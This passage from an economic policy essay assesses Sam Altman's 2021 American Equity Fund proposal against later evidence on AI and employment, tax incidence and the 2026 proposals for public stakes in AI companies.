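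But the labour share was falling long before capable AI arrived. Much of the decline came between 2000 and the early 2010s, and economists have blamed the move of factories abroad, the growing dominance of a few large companies and older kinds of automation. Any of these could still be lowering it. Altman wrote that "even more" power would shift, so he knew he was predicting that a trend would continue. Attributing the latest fall to AI would require evidence that the fall shows up in the jobs AI can do.

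There is some evidence of this among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to compare occupations highly exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, with less exposed ones. After late 2022, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the less exposed ones, even after adjusting for problems that affected a whole firm. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs.

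The pattern among these young workers may have other causes. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic stopped hiring. The pattern remained when the researchers left out technology firms, which weakens that explanation but does not rule it out.

For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) asked 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark about their use of chatbots and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Using chatbots made no significant difference to either, and the data ruled out an average effect larger than 1%. Both this study and the American one can be right, because a firm that keeps its staff but hires fewer beginners would show up in the American data and hardly at all in the Danish. Both studies end before the much stronger models of 2026.

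Altman expected the price of many kinds of labour to fall toward zero, but Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found that employment in the United States changed far more than pay. Employers hired fewer young programmers instead of offering them drastically lower salaries. For someone looking for a first job, this may be worse than a pay cut, and it does less to lower the price of goods.

AI can also make a person's work more valuable. Translation software competes with translators, but software that reduces a surgeon's paperwork lets the surgeon operate on more patients. Economists call such software a complement to the surgeon's work. OpenAI's *Intelligence Age*, a series of essays on "the next economy" that began in August 2026, includes one called *The eternal complement*. *Moore's Law for Everything* said little about complements, although it predicted that people would find new jobs, as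 they had after earlier technological revolutions.

### Altman on the economy's inertia

Altman has admitted that he was wrong about how quickly AI would disrupt the economy. In an August 2026 interview with the podcaster David Senra, he recalled expecting much more disruption soon after GPT-4 came out in 2023, with the software business "up for grabs right away". He said this didn't happen because "the economy just has so much inertia" and people keep buying from the same companies and using their tools in the same way. He also predicted a record boom in small businesses, but later than he had first expected (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*).

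Altman's admission was about what he believed in 2023, but it applies to the 2021 essay too. There he goes from machines that can do the work to goods that cost less, and barely discusses the steps between. Firms have to reorganise, customers have to switch and regulators have to agree before competition brings prices down. Altman now thinks the delay will make the transition smoother.

Inertia is also a convenient explanation for someone who sells AI, since it attributes the delay to customers. The alternative is that the products were less useful than he thought. One test is whether organisations with no old habits to overcome gain first, as they should if inertia is the main obstacle. OpenAI is one such organisation, and its staff have changed how they work. In *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), an October interview with John Collison of the payments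 company Stripe, Altman described a day when OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, stopped working. He replied "Not all the way" when Collison joked that everyone had forgotten how to code.

Altman's tone about jobs has changed more than his forecast. In 2021 he warned that most people would end up worse off unless governments changed their policies. He later complained to Senra that people in the industry had been telling the public that half of all jobs would disappear within a year. In the Collison interview he described the public's fear of a future in which "I will have no job" and no control over what happens, and said the industry had explained poorly why the technology was worth the risk.

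## The American Equity Fund tested, and what followed it

Altman's projected payment of $13,500 per adult depends on how much companies and land will be worth in 2031 and how much the tax itself would lower their prices. His growth assumption has held up so far, but he greatly underestimated the price drop.

### Company and land values

At the 7% annual growth Altman assumed, the $50 trillion of company value he cited would reach about $74 trillion in December 2026, and the $30 trillion of land would reach about $45 trillion.

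Company values were on course with Altman's projection at the end of 2025. It required $69.5 trillion by then, and the companies listed on American stock exchanges were worth close to $70 trillion. This was partly luck, because Altman's starting figure was too high, unless he was counting private companies, and his growth rate was too low, so the two errors cancelled out. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose 73% between the day of the essay and the end of 2025, when only 39% was needed. Listed companies must therefore have started at not much more than $40 trillion.

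Land is harder to check because no federal agency regularly publishes a total for private land. In a 2015 paper for the Bureau of Economic Analysis, William Larson estimated that all land in the 48 contiguous states was worth about $23 trillion in 2009. Property prices were depressed that year, so $30 trillion for 2021 is plausible. House prices rose by about a third between March 2021 and the end of 2025, slightly less than Altman's path requires, but they are only a rough guide to land values because the price of a house includes the building.

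Altman expected falling prices to make the payment buy more, but prices have risen since the essay, and $13,500 now buys what about $10,600 bought in March 2021.

### How far the tax would lower prices

Altman called it "a reasonable assumption" that the tax would lower the value of companies and land by 15%, and thought the value would recover within a few years. He showed no calculation. A standard one starts from the payout to shareholders, which is dividends plus share buybacks. Let D be next year's payout, g the growth rate of payouts and r the return investors require.

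1. Without the tax, the price is P = D / (r − g), so the payout yield y, which is D / P, equals r − g.
2. With a yearly tax at rate t, investors lose t times the new price N each year, so N = (D − tN) / y, which gives N = D / (y + t).
3. The price therefore falls by 1 − N / P = t / (y + t).

It makes no difference whether a company pays in cash or in new shares, because new shares shrink each existing owner's part of all later payouts.

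Large American companies pay out about 3% of their market value a year. With a payout rate (y) of 3% and a tax rate (t) of 2.5%, prices fall by 45%. The fall is this large because the tax rate is close to the payout rate. For prices to fall by only 15%, companies would have to pay out about 14% of their value every year.

If company and land values both fell by 45%, the yearly payment would be about $8,700. At 7% annual growth, values would take nine years to recover.

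Altman's estimate of a 15% fall in share prices would be about right if investors expected Congress to repeal the tax after seven years. The slow phase-in he proposed would reduce the fall less. Even if companies owed nothing for 13 years and then paid the full rate, their shares would lose about 31% as soon as investors were sure of the law, and the rest of the fall would follow as the date approached. Faster growth would offset more of the fall. If AI permanently raised the growth of payouts by two percentage points a year, and investors still wanted the same return, prices would end up only about 14% below their starting level. But Altman didn't include such a boost in his $13,500 estimate.

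Citizens would gain what the owners lost, so the country as a whole would not lose the 45%. The loss would fall on whoever owned shares or land when the law passed. Someone with $200,000 of shares in a retirement account would lose about $90,000 and need more than ten years of payments to make up for it. Anyone who bought shares later would pay the lower price and lose nothing.

### The GDP trigger

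Altman proposed that the full 2.5% tax rate apply only once GDP had grown by 50%, and wrote that the last such rise took 13 years. That is true only of nominal GDP. In the official figures, nominal GDP grew by a little over 50% between 2006 and 2019, while real GDP took about 20 years to grow that much.

By the third quarter of 2025, nominal GDP was about 37% higher than in early 2021 and real GDP about 14% higher. At recent growth rates, nominal GDP will pass the 50% mark around the middle of 2027 and real GDP around 2036. If Congress had passed the law in March 2021, the full tax would start after six years, in time for the 2031 payment. Altman expected AI to bring that date forward, but most of the growth needed to reach the trigger would have come from inflation. A trigger based on real GDP would have avoided this but postponed the full payment well beyond 2031.

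### Objections to the fund

Taxing companies in their own shares has academic support. In *A Wealth Tax on Corporations' Stock* (2022), the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman proposed that companies based in G20 countries pay 0.2% of the value of their stock each year, in new shares if they prefer. They estimated the tax would raise about $180 billion a year. Altman's rate is more than twelve times as high. By the formula above, a 0.2% tax would lower share prices by about 6%.

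Private companies have no market price, but a tax paid in shares mostly avoids this problem because the government can take 2.5% of a company's shares without knowing what the company is worth. It only needs to know which companies owe the tax, and Altman's threshold of $1 billion in revenue determines that. However, a citizen who receives shares in a private company may find them hard to sell.

Landowners could not avoid the problem this way, because they would pay in dollars on an official estimate of their land's value. Pittsburgh taxed land more heavily than buildings for most of the twentieth century but ended the policy in 2001, after a reassessment sharply raised many owners' bills. Most households would still gain under Altman's plan. On his figures, a couple would receive about $10,200 a year in cash, enough to cover the tax on a plot worth about $400,000. Farmers would do worse.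 Cropland rents for roughly 3% of its price, so the tax would take nearly half the rent even after land prices had adjusted.

Altman's test based on American revenue would stop an American company from escaping the tax by changing its address, but it leaves unclear how to treat Toyota or Samsung, which also sell a great deal in America. If they owed 2.5% of their worldwide value, other governments would probably tax American companies the same way. Saez and Zucman's proposal avoids much of this problem because the G20 countries would act together.

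Altman wanted a constitutional amendment to stop voters from raising the rate too far. The formula suggests there would be a weaker limit even without one, because doubling the rate to 5% would further lower the prices being taxed and so raise the yearly payment by only about 38%. He would probably have needed an amendment anyway. The US Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct tax" among the states by population, and a tax on land is the standard example. Without an amendment, landowners in states with cheap land would have to pay a higher rate than those in states with expensive land. An amendment needs the approval of 38 states, which is hard to reconcile with Altman's confidence that the fund would be easy to sell to voters.

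A deeper difficulty is political. Altman predicted that power would move from workers to owners, but his plan asks Congress to impose a very large tax on those owners. The longer Congress waits, the stronger the tax's opponents become. The best reply is that Altman wanted to start early with small payments, but he did not explain who would defeat the owners if they resisted.

### The cash trial

While the fund remained an idea, Altman helped finance an experiment in giving people cash. OpenResearch, a nonprofit he had founded, gave 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions. Another 2,000 people received $50 a month for comparison. All participants were between 21 and 40 when they joined.

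The researchers published the first results in July 2024. People who received $1,000 a month worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week than the comparison group and were two percentage points less likely to have a job. Their income excluding the payments was about $1,500 a year lower, a drop equal to an eighth of the payments. They spent more on food, rent and transport, and gave more help to other people.

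The payment of $12,000 a year was close to what Altman had promised from the fund, so the trial is a fair guide to how younger people on low incomes would react. Participants worked a little less and were still far better off. People might reduce their work more if they knew the money would last for life. The trial also could not show what would happen to rents if every adult received such a payment, or to share prices if companies had to fund it.

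### From cash to computing power

On the *All-In* podcast in May 2024, Altman suggested that instead of cash, everyone might get a share of the computing power of a future model, GPT-7. They could use their share, resell it or donate it to cancer research. In *Three Observations* (2025), he raised the "strange-sounding" idea of a "compute budget" for everyone on Earth, but added that making AI as cheap as possible might achieve the same thing.

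A compute budget is very different from what the essay proposed. Under the American Equity Fund, a citizen would own part of Amazon and part of the value of Manhattan. A compute budget gives its holder something to use or sell, but no claim on land, which Altman still expected to become more expensive. The budget's value also depends on how it is defined. If the price of a given level of AI falls tenfold a year, as Altman estimated, a fixed amount of AI use worth $1,000 today will be worth $100 next year. A fixed percentage of the world's computing power would hold its value better, but somebody would have to take that percentage from the companies that own the machines.

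### A public stake in AI companies

In April 2026 OpenAI returned to the idea of shared ownership with a policy paper calling for a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake, including people with no investments, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the page that introduces the paper, called the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and offered research grants to people who wanted to develop them. In August OpenAI awarded grants to 14 projects.

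Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, went much further at the start of June, proposing that the public own half of the big AI companies. Altman asked for a meeting that same week. Altman told Sanders that he too wanted the public to own shares in AI companies but could not support 50%, according to *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman's private one-hour meeting* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026). President Trump also liked the idea of a public stake and told reporters it "would make 'em rich" (Axios, *Trump*, 2026).

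Bernie Sanders introduced his bill on 18 June. AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales would pay a one-time tax of 50% in stock. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, his Senate office estimates the fund's value at $7 trillion and proposes to start by paying out 5% a year, or just over $1,000 per person. A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and could block company decisions. CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* noted that the bill is unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress.

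At the beginning of July, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government 5% of its shares. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, the stake would be worth about $42.6 billion, or roughly $125 for each American if the government sold it all and shared out the money. Altman also wanted the other leading American AI companies to give 5%. The model was the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a dividend, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake*.

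The proposals differ greatly in size:

| Proposal | Who gives up shares | How much | Possible yearly payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Equity Fund (2021) | All large companies, plus a cash tax on land | 2.5% every year | $8,700 to $13,600 per adult after ten years |
| Sanders's bill (2026) | Large AI companies | 50% once | Just over $1,000 per person |
| OpenAI's proposal (2026) | Leading AI companies | 5% once | About $100 per person |

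The $100 estimate is generous because it uses the company valuations and the 5% payout in Sanders's plan, and OpenAI's proposal may cover fewer companies.

Under the 2021 plan, OpenAI would hand over about 5% of its shares over two years and about 22% over ten. Because investors would also count the later years, a permanent tax of 2.5% a year would cost the owners of an average company 45% of the value of their shares, nearly as much as the one-time 50% that Altman told Sanders he could not support. The plans differ more on control, since Altman would have spread the shares among millions of citizens, while Sanders wants a public body to vote them as a block.

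Critics saw OpenAI's offer as an attempt to buy political favour. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic called it a "political move" in Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). At the time, the White House was deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6* noted the timing. That is weaker evidence of a political motive than it looks, because Altman had first pitched the idea to Trump in early 2025, according to Fortune (2026), and had argued for public ownership of companies in 2021. Whatever his motives, a government that owned part of OpenAI would have a conflict of interest, because it would gain financially from approving the company's models.

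Axios reported that a deal with the AI companies would probably need a new act of Congress, whereas the government had acquired 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel under an existing law, the CHIPS Act. Google, Meta and Anthropic had not said they would join.

In October, Anthropic instead committed 5% of its shares to its own fund, subject to stockholders' approval, and said its board could add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The fund might give money directly to particular groups of people, according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). Pollard's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) valued the company at $1.5 trillion for its stock market debut in November, which makes 5% worth $75 billion. But Anthropic wholly owns the fund, so citizens receive no shares and have no right to a payment.

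By December 2026 Congress had not enacted the American Equity Fund or a public stake in the AI companies. The closest measure in law is a 2025 program of investment accounts for children, into which the government pays $1,000 for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. In *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) reported in October that the companies had not settled how their own schemes would work or who would choose the beneficiaries.
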